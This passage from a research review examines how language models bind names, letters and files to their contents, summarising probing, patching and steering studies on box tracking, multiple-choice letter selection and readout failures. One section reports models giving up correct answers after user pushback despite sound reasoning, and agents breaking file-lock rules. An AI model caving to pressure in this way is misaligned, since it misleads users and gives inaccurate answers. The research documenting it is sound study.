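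These models were often wrong, which weakens the conclusion. Without worked examples in the prompt, CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of non-empty boxes only 2% to 29% of the time, depending on the number of changes. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern of probe results in this format, with an accuracy of 26% to 56%. With two worked examples, its accuracy was 91% after one change to the box and 57% after seven. A model that tracks changes more reliably may keep a better record of them. A linear probe can also miss information in an unfamiliar form.

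*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) describes models trained or fine-tuned to follow a series of rearrangements. Some learned to combine short sequences of moves into longer ones from layer to layer, and others first used a shortcut based on whether the number of swaps was odd or even. The study does not establish whether models do anything similar when they read ordinary descriptions.

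### Removing an object everywhere

Removal is harder to study than the other changes because success means the model does not mention an object. Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a "remove tag" to the object, which makes them less likely to name it later. Probes could decode this tag at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the object's name brought the object back into the models' answers, but erasing it at the box number had no effect.

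The model therefore records that someone removed the jar without properly linking this to the box it came from. This caused no errors in the original test because no two boxes held the same kind of object. To expose the problem, Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the model should still name the object. The percentages show how often the model left the object out.

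| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| The text says to remove a hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes only one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and later puts it into another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the tag in the failed cases restored the object about 60% to 75% of the time, which supports the explanation. Erasing it worked less well for the returning peach (24% in CodeLlama-13B), probably because the model also had to work out that the return came after the removal.

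The second situation is common with files, because two folders can each contain a file called "notes.txt". If an agent's model used such a tag and the agent deleted one of these files, it could treat the other as deleted too. It might then recreate a file that still exists, or leave it out of a backup. The third situation would arise if a user restored a deleted file. Llama-3.1-70B handled the third situation almost perfectly, so these failures do not all persist in larger models.

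### Where the two accounts agree

Oh and Demberg agree with Tang and colleagues that the models they studied leave the original pairings largely as they were and work out the current state when a question requires it. Both found that information about a change is present before the question. In the swap texts this information concerned the boxes, while in the removal texts the part that had an effect was at the object.

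The wording may explain that difference. "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the object, so the model can mark it directly, whereas "swap the items of Box S and Box R" names only the boxes. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects is also one reason their models did not track changes step by step. The swap results count somewhat against this idea, because the models also left the old pairings in place when the instruction named no objects.

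Oh and Demberg report that the model does the final lookup in steps, first finding the other box and then the object, while Tang and colleagues report that it gathers information in parallel. These findings are compatible, because a model can take several steps to answer one question without reconstructing every earlier state. Oh and Demberg traced the heads for a single swap and added a second, irrelevant swap only in a further check. Their experiments do not show whether the model could follow an object through three successive swaps, which would require it to apply three conversions in the right order.

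### When an agent changes the files

An agent causes many of these changes itself. Suppose it renames "contract.docx" to "old.docx" and then renames "draft.docx" to "contract.docx". In its log, "contract.docx" now refers to two different files. If the user asks it to delete the old contract, it must apply both changes in order. If it used the original pairing, it would delete "contract.docx", which is now the draft. Replacing a file's contents creates the same difficulty without changing any name.

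*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as agents in a small simulated file system, whereas the experiments with boxes and variables did not test agents. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. It received the state of every lock at the start, and later messages reported that a particular file's lock had changed, without giving its new state. The agent had to combine the starting state with the changes, which requires counting as well as binding, because a lock that changes twice returns to its starting state.

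When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. When it reasoned before each command, between 1.4% and 2.3% did, depending on how much of its earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning reduced the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a file was locked. They measured how well the answers separated locked from unlocked files, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the lock had not changed since the text last stated its value. When the lock had changed an odd number of times, making the stated value out of date, the model scored 0.28, far enough below chance to show that it systematically favoured the old value. Reasoning raised that score to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on the changed locks with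 or without reasoning, so it could barely tell locked files from unlocked ones but showed no clear preference for the old value.

However, failures to update the lock do not explain most of the forbidden commands. Without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that the text had last described as locked and that had not changed since. The model almost always answered questions about such files correctly.

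Updating did matter when the agent had written notes. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and a newly announced change then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 31 cases if its notes were still in the prompt and in 10 if they were not. With notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. All 21 files had also changed earlier in the log, which suggests that the model confused the new announcement with an old one. In a repeat of the test, numbering the announcements reduced such errors from 26 to 13.

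An outdated answer can also have a cause outside the model. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a coding agent reads in a file that a shop offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Another process then lowers the threshold to 50. The agent is asked about an order of 60 and answers that the order does not qualify. This is a false belief about the environment rather than a failure to rebind, because the new threshold never reached the model. Reading the file again before answering could prevent either kind of error.

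## Choosing the letter of the right answer

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to find the right answer and name the letter that stands for it. "C" can stand for "white" in one question and "brown" in the next, so the model has to bind letters to answers from the text alone, as it has to bind file names to contents. A model can find the right answer and still name the wrong letter, and a benchmark that records only letters will count this as a failure to find the answer.

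### Asking the same question in every order

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, gave GPT-3 a question with the options "pizza", "lollipop" and "French beans", in that order. GPT-3 favoured A, pizza. When they reversed the order, it still favoured A, now French beans. They call the ability GPT-3 lacked here "multiple choice symbol binding".

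The "proportion of plurality agreement" measures how consistently a model picks the same answer when the options are reordered. The test presents each question with its options in every possible order and counts how often the model picks its most frequent answer. Four options can appear in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. If the model picks the same answer in 18 of them, regardless of its letter, it scores 18/24 = 0.75 on that question. The model's overall score is the average over all questions.

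A model that always outputs "A" picks each answer in 6 of the 24 orders and scores 0.25, the lowest possible. A model that guesses at random for each order scores about 0.35, because it will usually pick one answer more often than the others by chance, so a score slightly above 0.25 is not evidence of binding. A model that picks the same wrong answer in every order scores 1, the highest possible.

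On 100 science questions in 2022, Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored far higher than the other models. Both were made by training GPT-3 further, and GPT-3 itself scored about half as high. GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 0.25. Size alone did not help, since Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, scored below GPT-3. Robinson and colleagues suspected that training on code teaches binding, because programs constantly refer to things by arbitrary names, but a version of GPT-2 trained on code scored barely higher than the original.

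Weak binding lowered GPT-3's accuracy. An older method avoids letters by having the model score the text of each answer separately. On the full set of questions, GPT-3 was right 57% of the time with the best version of this method and 41% when it had to name a letter. Codex improved from 66% with the older method to 83% with letters, probably because it could compare the options side by side.

These scores are now out of date. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 five-option questions from the American law-school admission test, once in the original order and once with the options shuffled. Shuffling changed the outcome on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions for the six larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on 25% to 30% for the two small models, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters. None of the models systematically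 favoured a position.

High accuracy guarantees part of this stability. If a model picks different answers in two orders, at least one of them is wrong, so a model that is right 98% of the time in both orders can change its answer on at most 4% of the questions. Ku's larger models have newer successors, but testing those on questions they almost always get right would also reveal little about their binding. The order can affect more answers when the questions are harder or have no right answer.

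### How the answer becomes a letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed account of how a large model chooses the letter of the right answer, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. They studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on exam questions from six subjects. Thirty-two of its 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 per-token networks accounted for 80% of the direct contributions that raised the right letter's score. When the outputs of these 45 components were copied from a run on another question, the model usually named that question's letter.

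Some attention heads, called "content gatherers", move information from the text of the right option to the last token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to find the matching letter among A, B, C and D, and raise that letter's score. Since each letter comes before its option, the vector at the letter cannot contain the option's text. The heads must therefore match something else, which Lieberum and colleagues found is partly the letter's place in the list, much like the ordering IDs in lists of boxes.

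An answer's place in the list explained only part of how the correct letter heads worked. The researchers compressed these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss on ordinary questions. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, copying the compressed signal had only a third to a half of the full effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, and Chinchilla did poorly. The model had apparently learned a procedure that was partly general and partly specific to the usual letters.

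Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar division of labour in the open models Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They took two versions of each question, with the right answer in different places, and patched the last token's vector from one version into the other. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, patching at layer 24 or later switched the answer, and a single attention head in layer 24 was responsible. Later layers mainly raised the chosen letter's score.

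The models needed more layers to choose the right letter when the letters were unusual. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the question. Olmo switched to the right letter at layer 29, and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. In Olmo, copying a vector from a question with unusual letters also had its full effect only at layer 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may determine the answer's place in the list and layer 29 the letter at that place.

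### Separating the winner from its letter

Both studies concentrated on the last token, where the model may already have chosen. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked earlier in the text in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions and 100 questions that contain their own answer, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

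Wong and colleagues trained a probe to predict the winning option from the vectors after the last option. In ordinary questions the first option is always A, so a probe that has learned to predict "A" may be detecting either the letter or the first position. To separate the two, they shuffled the letters and kept the contents in order. For example, "(A) white, (B) grey, (C) black, (D) brown" might become "(C) white, (A) grey, (D) black, (B) brown", where white is still first but now has the letter C.

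They then applied the same probes without retraining them. In the middle layers, at the line break after the last option, the probes could still identify the winner's place, but they could not identify its letter in any layer. In the late layers, at the words that introduce the answer, the probes identified the letter almost perfectly but could no longer identify the place. The models thus seem to select a winner as soon as they have read the options, and to bind it to a letter only when they are about to answer.

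To test whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues patched the part of the vector that the probe reads. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the score of the letter that was right in the original, "clean" question. The corrupted question has a different right letter. If the letter scores 10 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 9 after patching, faithfulness is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the letter's score.

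Patching the four-way winner signal at the end of the options had almost no effect. Patching it at the opening bracket just before the answer had a strong effect, with faithfulness above 1 in some cases. The early signal can be decoded, but this experiment does not show that it controls the answer.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the early stage matters. After each option, the models also carry a signal for whether that option is right. Wong and colleagues corrupted the questions in two ways, by moving the letters and by moving the contents. They then copied the signal from each clean option to the option with either the same letter or the same text. Matching by letter gave a faithfulness of 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen, while matching by text gave between −0.28 and 0.05.

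Wong and colleagues take this to mean that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler reading is that the models judge whether each option is right, then use that judgement to choose a letter. If white is the right answer in both versions, copying the signal from "white" to "white" replaces one "right" signal with another and should change nothing. Copying it to whichever option now has white's old letter marks a wrong option as right, and the models then tend to name that option's letter.

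Such a process could fail in two ways. The model could select the wrong option, or it could select the right one and then attach another option's letter to it. In the second case, a probe after the last option should identify the right option's position even though the model outputs the wrong letter. Wong and colleagues did not study letter or position biases, so it is unknown how many ordinary errors are of this second kind. They also tested only two fairly small models, using one question format and answers without written reasoning.

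### Other reasons for a wrong letter

A wrong letter is weak evidence of misbinding, because a model that doesn't know the answer may also choose the wrong letter. The best control is a question that requires no knowledge. Wiegreffe and colleagues used questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested could always answer with the word "yellow," so any failure to name the letter was due to the multiple-choice format. An early version of Olmo 7B named the correct letter little more often than chance. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the model's accuracy rose to nearly 100%, though it remained poor at harder benchmarks.

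Several finished models were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour task but made many mistakes on real exam questions. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. That is plausible but not certain, because on harder questions the right letter had a smaller lead over the others, even when the model answered correctly. The binding step could therefore work when one answer is clearly ahead but fail when the answers are close.

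Another control is to score the same questions by the text of the answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla scored 32% by text and 26% by letter, where chance was 25%. It had a slight ability to pick the right answer by text, which it could not transfer to letters. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% by text and 68% by letter.

#### Favourite letters and positions

GPT-3's loyalty to "A" might also reflect a liking for that letter. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, separated such preferences from general instability in 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each answer appeared once under each letter. A model that sticks to one answer then uses every letter equally often, whether the answer is right or wrong. Only questions on which it changes its answer can make its use of letters uneven. This gives an exact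 relation:

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the flipped answers

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes, and unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose one model flips on 20% of four-option questions, and "A" makes up 55% of its answers to those questions while the other letters make up 15% each. A second model flips on 40%, and "A" makes up 40% of its answers to those questions while the other letters make up 20% each. Both models answer "A" 31% of the time overall and have an unevenness of 0.035, even though the first has a stronger preference for "A" and is more stable.

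Dividing each letter's probability by the model's general preference for that letter made the flipped answers more evenly spread but removed almost none of the flips, so letter preference alone does not explain most of the instability. Asking each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and combining the probabilities removed about a third of the flips, partly because models settled on the same wrong answer.

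Flips were most common on questions where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one question that flips and one that does not, choosing the one with the smaller gap between those probabilities would identify the flipped question about 85% of the time. Ok and colleagues treat a small gap as a sign of uncertainty. The model could be uncertain about the answer, but a small gap could also occur when it is sure of the answer and unsure of its letter. Repeating the measurement on the colour questions would help distinguish these explanations.

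Rotating the answers also cannot separate a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position, since A always comes first. Separating them requires changing the letters while keeping the positions, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did when they labeled the answers Q, Z, R and X.

Commercial models still show preferences of this kind when no answer is clearly right. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) asked models to make decisions in international crises, with the options in random order. On one set of two-option questions, GPT chose the second option 62% of the time and Claude 55%, while Gemini chose each option almost equally often. On another set, none of the three had a noticeable preference. The position of the options can also determine whether a model answers at all. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports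 that moving the options made the model switch between answering and choosing "unknown" on 7.8% of questions about social bias.

#### Misunderstanding the format

Some models fail to give a letter. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), Gemma-3 sometimes returned a number it had calculated instead of the letter next to that number. A grader that accepts only letters would mark this as a failure, even though the model may not have matched an answer to the wrong letter. Counting unusable answers separately from wrong letters avoids confusing the two.

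Models can also fail when the right choice is "none of the other answers". In *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*, Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to complete 100 Italian proverbs exactly, but offered only false endings and "none of the other answers". GPT-4o's accuracy was 64%, compared with 92% when the true ending was among the options. Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 75% to 6%. For most models, the most common mistake was to choose an ending with the same literal meaning as the true one, which suggests that they were choosing the closest match.

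However, this ending was always option B, and "none of the other answers" was always E. A preference for B or a reluctance to say E would have produced some of the same errors. Moving the options around would show whether it did, and Mensa and colleagues recommend this for future work.

Correct letters also need a control, because a model may recognise the right option from its wording alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models the options of 400 legal questions without the questions, and placed the right option in each of the four positions in turn. Average accuracy over the four placements stayed within 0.022 of accuracy in the printed order, so a bias towards one position did not explain the models' accuracy. Shuffling the options removes the advantage of such a bias but leaves any telltale wording in place.

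### When the reasoning and the letter disagree

A model's written reasoning seems to show directly both whether it found the answer and whether it chose the matching letter. If the model argues for one option and then gives another's letter, it has apparently found the answer but failed to match it to its letter. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) checked by hand the reasoning of five models on 300 school maths problems with five options each.

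| Model | Correct reasoning | Correct option |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 89.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.0% | 11.7% |

These gaps don't measure misbinding alone. The smallest model scored below the 20% expected from random letters, probably because it often failed to give a usable letter. In about 9% of the faulty Llama outputs, the calculation was valid but the chosen option was wrong, a category that includes mistakes in converting decimals or units. Another 14% of those outputs failed to choose "something else" when none of the listed numbers was right. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

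Newer models contradict themselves less often on ordinary questions. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answers from the reasoning of six open models and had Llama-4-Scout, one of the six, judge which option the remaining text supported. In English, the reasoning failed to support the chosen letter in 0.9% of cases for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode and in up to 3.1% for the other models. Among wrong answers, the rate was 3.4% to 12.9%. In Korean, the rate over all answers was 8.5% to 13.3%.

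Even these low rates probably overstate how often models give the wrong letter for the answer they reached, because they include reasoning that reached no clear conclusion. The judge was also unreliable. It agreed with human annotators on which option the reasoning supported in only 62.5% of the 24 cases that Ovalle and colleagues compared.

The proverbs provide clearer cases. Qwen 3, a model with 235 billion parameters, got 113 of 300 answers wrong. Fourteen of those contradicted the letter on which its reasoning had ended, and all 14 would have been right if the model had kept that letter. DeepSeek R1 got 87 of 300 wrong. Six of those contradicted its reasoning in the same way, and five would have been right with the earlier letter. These contradictions affected 4.7% of Qwen 3's answers and 2% of DeepSeek R1's.

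When a user pressures a model, its wrong answers disagree with its reasoning much more often. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models 700 general-knowledge questions and 700 harder exam questions, then challenged each answer eight times with doubts, appeals to experts or wrong suggestions. The first time a correct answer turned wrong, they checked whether the reasoning still supported the right option.

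| Model | General knowledge | Harder exam questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 34 of 67 | 20 of 40 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 23 of 179 | 12 of 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12 of 14 | 9 of 17 |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning within its answer | 4 of 21 | 2 of 9 |

Reasoning made Qwen3-32B less likely to give in, but when it did give in, its reasoning was still right about half the time. GPT-4o, as an independent judge, extracted the same letter from the reasoning in 86 of 100 such cases and found no clear conclusion in 13. The counts for the other two models are too small for firm comparisons.

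One example shows why this is probably not misbinding. Asked where tonsillar tissue is found, Qwen3-32B first chose C, "between the palatoglossal and palatopharyngeal folds". After the user wrote "Are you sure?", its reasoning again concluded that the answer was C, but it then answered "D. at all three sites". The model paired D with the correct option text, but it had switched answers. When Li and colleagues removed the options and asked for short written answers, the reasoning was still right in 55% of the first failures, even though there were no letters to confuse.

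Directly after its reasoning, Qwen3-32B favoured the right letter in 84% of the cases in which its reasoning was right but its final answer was wrong. The fault therefore seems to arise between the end of the reasoning and the finished answer. The model may be attending to the user's wrong suggestion, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Having the model rewrite its answers to match its reasoning made things worse. On the general-knowledge questions, this harmed 56% of the rewritten answers and corrected 13%.

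The contradictions in the proverb test don't isolate misbinding either, because the reasoning had already named a letter and the model only had to copy it. A stricter test would present the options without letters, let the model reason to a conclusion such as "between the folds", and then assign the letters. If the model repeated the right text but gave another option's letter, the error would be in the binding.

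## Correct pairings that do not reach the output

A model's written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what it represents. Two studies from 2026 looked for readout failures inside models. Both gave models lists of pairs and, for the questions a model answered wrongly, tested whether a probe could still decode the right answer from the same run.

### Probing the wrong answers

Ravulapalli and colleagues paired eight nouns with eight one-word tasks, added 64 random tokens, and asked for one noun's task. The pairings were new in every text. For each of 16 open models, they trained probes on 200 texts, chose the best layer on another 200, and measured the result on 200 more. Choosing the layer on the final 200 would have inflated the score, because one of dozens of layers will do well by luck.

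Two models made too few mistakes to analyse. When the other 14 were wrong, the probe identified the right task about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. The figure was 65% for OPT-1.3B and below the baseline for the two smallest models. For eight further models, tested with four pairs and no random tokens, it ranged from 47% to 80%, against a baseline of 25%.

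These percentages are not the share of mistakes that are readout failures. Suppose the right task is perfectly readable in a fraction f of the mistakes, and the probe guesses among the eight tasks in the rest. Then

f + (1 − f)/8 = 0.321, so f ≈ 0.22

Under this simple assumption, about a fifth of the mistakes would be readout failures. The true share could be higher, because a probe can incorrectly decode a pairing that the model represents.

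The probes passed the check that changes only the question in every model except the smallest. That check covered right and wrong answers together, so it is weaker evidence about the mistakes alone. Among the 14 models, the fewer mistakes a model made, the more readable the correct pairing tended to be in those mistakes. Readout failures might therefore make up a larger share of stronger models' mistakes, but the two most accurate models made too few mistakes to test this.

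The result did not extend to pairings that a later instruction replaced or that held only in a stated part of the text. When the model made mistakes on these pairings, the probe did little better than guessing among the listed tasks. Stating the replacement rule in the prompt did not improve the model's accuracy. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that even Llama-3.1-70B had no complete, updated record of the boxes at the last token. An agent that uses a file's old name after a change may never have worked out the current pairing, in which case a probe could not find it.

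### Steering without the right answer

To test whether the decoded task could change the output, Ravulapalli and colleagues steered eight models on lists of six pairs with 256 tokens of code-like filler. They calculated the average vector for each task, then moved the vector at the last token away from the task the model had named and towards the one the probe had decoded:

h′ = h + 0.5 |h| u

Here |h| is the length of the original vector, and u is the unit vector pointing from the average for the named task to the average for the decoded task. If the probe agreed with the model, the method changed nothing. The method never used the right answer, so it could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

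Steering raised accuracy by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, already at 89%, barely changed. Steering by the same amount in a random direction repaired only 2% to 18% of the mistakes. Depending on the model, 64% to 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct.

In a further experiment, steering towards the true answer repaired nearly all mistakes in several models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so the chosen layer evidently had little control over that model's output. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance for four small models from other families, the method repaired at most 19% of mistakes, and even steering towards the true answer repaired only 13% to 38%.

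These results show that the probe often decoded the right task and that the steered layer can affect the output. But the added vector contains the average pattern for the decoded task, so it could push the output toward that task even if the model had not encoded the pairing at all.

### No answer or the wrong answer

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model can fail to report a value. A typical text gives KEY1 the value "apple" and, after some filler, gives KEY2 the value "banana". After more filler, the model is asked for KEY1's value. About 50 words count as candidate answers. To provoke mistakes, the filler repeats the competing value, in this case "banana", 12 times.

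Two differences between token scores classify each mistake:

gate margin = best candidate's score − best other token's score

value margin = right candidate's score − best wrong candidate's score

Suppose "apple" scores 6, "banana" 8 and a comma 5. The gate margin is 3, so the model outputs a candidate, but the value margin is −2, so it outputs the wrong one, "banana". If the comma scored 9, the gate margin would be −1 and the model would output the comma instead of a candidate. Karim and colleagues call outputting the wrong candidate a "binding" error and outputting no candidate a "gating" error.

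In nearly all of the main tests, on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, most mistakes consisted of naming a wrong candidate. The type of mistake depended heavily on the filler. When the filler repeated a single neutral token 512 times, 99% of Qwen2.5-3B's mistakes were failures to name any candidate. In another variant, the text had only one key and the filler repeated a different value. With 256 tokens of filler, the same model answered correctly 24% of the time, although the right value outscored every other candidate 91% of the time. The model had apparently found the value but output something that was not a candidate.

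In the task with two keys and 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B decoded the right value in 74% of the cases where the model chose a wrong candidate. Chance was about 2%, and a probe on a middle layer reached 8%. The final-layer probe did worse in the other three conditions. With two keys and 512 tokens of filler, it decoded the right value in 39% of these cases. When one key received several values in turn and the question asked for the first, it did so in 35% with 256 tokens and 12% with 512.

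Under the definitions applied to the two files, many of these "binding" errors are readout failures, because the model named the wrong value while its last layer still contained the right one. Karim and colleagues also place both types of error in a readout stage, so the disagreement is largely about the word "binding".

Two reasons for doubt remain. First, the template always asks about KEY1, so a probe could learn to decode the value that came earlier without using any link to the question. Changing the question to KEY2 would test this. Second, some of the failure may lie in retrieval, if misleading filler changes what attention brings to the last token. In all three models, patching in the outputs of some individual late attention layers from runs with harmless filler restored part of the right value's lead, up to 36% in Gemma-2-2B. Copying the outputs of several late MLPs had the opposite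 effect, particularly in Qwen and Gemma.

### How much information the probe finds

Karim and colleagues convert accuracy into an amount of information with Fano's inequality. If M candidates are equally likely and a reader is wrong with probability ε, its choices carry at least this much information about the right answer:

I ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1)

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

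The first term is the uncertainty before reading anything. The formula then subtracts the uncertainty about whether the reading is correct, and the uncertainty that remains about the other M − 1 candidates when it is not. With 50 candidates and the probe's exact accuracy of 73.9%, ε is 0.261 and the result is

3.91 − 0.57 − 1.02 = 2.32 nats

or about 3.3 bits, out of a possible 5.6. The model's own choice among the candidates was right 25.5% of the time, which gives at least 0.45 nats.

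The comparison is not fully rigorous, because the 0.45 covers all trials, whereas the 2.32 covers only those where the model chose a wrong candidate. Some values may be more common among those trials, which would break the assumption that all 50 are equally likely. Karim and colleagues therefore treat 2.32 as an illustration, not a formal bound.

The model's figure is also only a lower limit on the information its answers carry. A model that always named the candidate alphabetically after the correct one would never be right, but its answers would carry the full 3.91 nats, because anyone who knew the rule could work out the correct candidate. Showing that a model uses less information than it has requires an upper limit on what its answers carry, which low accuracy alone does not provide.

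### Restating the pair near the question

Karim and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by restating the correct pair every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from answering none of 400 questions about KEY1 correctly to answering 399 correctly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 0% to 85% on the same task with 2,048 tokens of filler.

In one case, restating the pair barely helped. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to report the first of several values after 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the pair raised its accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues say this happened because the model had stopped naming candidates. That was probably not the only problem, because in their measurements the right value still scored an average of 1.35 below the best wrong one after the restatements.

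They also tested two larger models on notes with randomly ordered answer options. With 2,048 tokens of filler, restating the pair raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9b-it's from 82% to 100%.

Restating the pairing would also help a model that had lost it, so the recovery does not prove that the models had the pairing all along. Karim and colleagues did not report results for irrelevant or false restatements, which would show whether the content mattered or only the repeated format. Ravulapalli and colleagues did test false ones, and inserting a wrong pair before the question lowered accuracy in all 18 runs, by 0.096 on average. Inserting the pair that the probe had decoded usually raised accuracy.

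DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved the most, from 28% to 69% accuracy. Steering had raised its accuracy only from 25% to 29%, although on lists of a different length. Every layer processes a pair written in the text, so the pair can help even when an intervention at one layer does not. But the most accurate of the six models fell from 94% to 89%, presumably because the probe sometimes contradicted a correct answer.

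An agent could apply the same remedy without a probe by rereading the list of files just before deleting one. The benefit depends on copying the pair from the list, because an agent that restated it incorrectly from memory would be more likely to delete the wrong file.

### Imprecise attention or interference

In both readout failures and swap errors, something goes wrong between storing a pair and naming the answer. One explanation is that attention is imprecise and takes in neighbouring or irrelevant items. Another is that attention selects the right item, but the contents of other items interfere with the decision.

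Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed the case for imprecise attention. They considered long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or adding large numbers, where each step should use only a few tokens. In their model, small errors in attention accumulate into an error vector, and the output is wrong once this vector exceeds a certain length. If errors can plausibly go in two directions, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

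a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. With r = 0.001, accuracy is almost 100% for a list of 10 items, 92% for 20, 46% for 40 and 14% for 80. A model can therefore seem reliable on short lists and fail on longer ones without any change in its method.

The general formula, in which the number of directions can vary, fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on nearly all of eight tasks. It did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition until the prompt specified a method. Raju and Netrapalli also had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply numbers as polynomials, which attaches a label such as x³ to each digit. Flash then outperformed the larger Pro model, which was given an ordinary prompt.

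This evidence comes entirely from the models' answers. Any disturbance, including interference from other items, could produce a similar curve if it grows with length and causes a mistake once it passes some threshold. The labels could also reduce interference, since they make the digits easier to tell apart.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares the explanations by examining the internals of 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models performed the N-back task, a memory test in which they must say whether each letter in a sequence matches the one N places earlier. In the sequence "r, t, k, r" with N = 2, the last letter is compared with "t", so the answer is "no match". The first "r" is a lure because it matches the last letter but is one place too early. At N = 2, the models typically answered "match" for 79% of lures next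 to the correct place, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

When a model missed a true match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task had usually attended to the right place. They attended more to a neighbouring place in only 7% to 16% of these cases. In 27% to 43%, the heads' output also pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

For lures, however, the heads attended more to a neighbouring place in 91% to 96% of the errors. Gong explains that the heads search for the current letter and therefore find the lure. The model should then reject the lure because of its position. A probe could decode that the match was in the wrong place in 95% of these errors at N = 2, but the models made little use of this information in their decisions. Deleting the wrong file is more like a lure error than an overlooked match, so the evidence that attention finds the right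 item is weakest for the errors that matter most here.

Gong also intervened on the models and measured how well each one separated matches from non-matches, in units of the spread of its responses (0 means no separation). Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads improved this measure by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the identity information for every letter except the one N places back improved it by 0.60, while removing the same amount of random information had almost no effect. The largest model did better at N = 3 with this identity information removed than at N = 2 with no intervention.

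Gong takes the difference as support for interference. But blurring the other letters would also help if attention were imprecise, because attending to a wrong letter would do less harm if that letter were blurred. The small effect of sharpening is better evidence against imprecise attention, although sharpening cannot help a head whose query is wrong. Imprecision did limit the tiny transformers with a single attention layer that Gong trained on the task, but adding a second layer removed the decline with N.

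The two studies tested different models on different tasks, so both explanations could be right in their own settings. For lists of files, clear labels should help if the agent looks in the wrong place, while removing irrelevant files from the prompt should help under either explanation.

### Reading whole facts from the vectors

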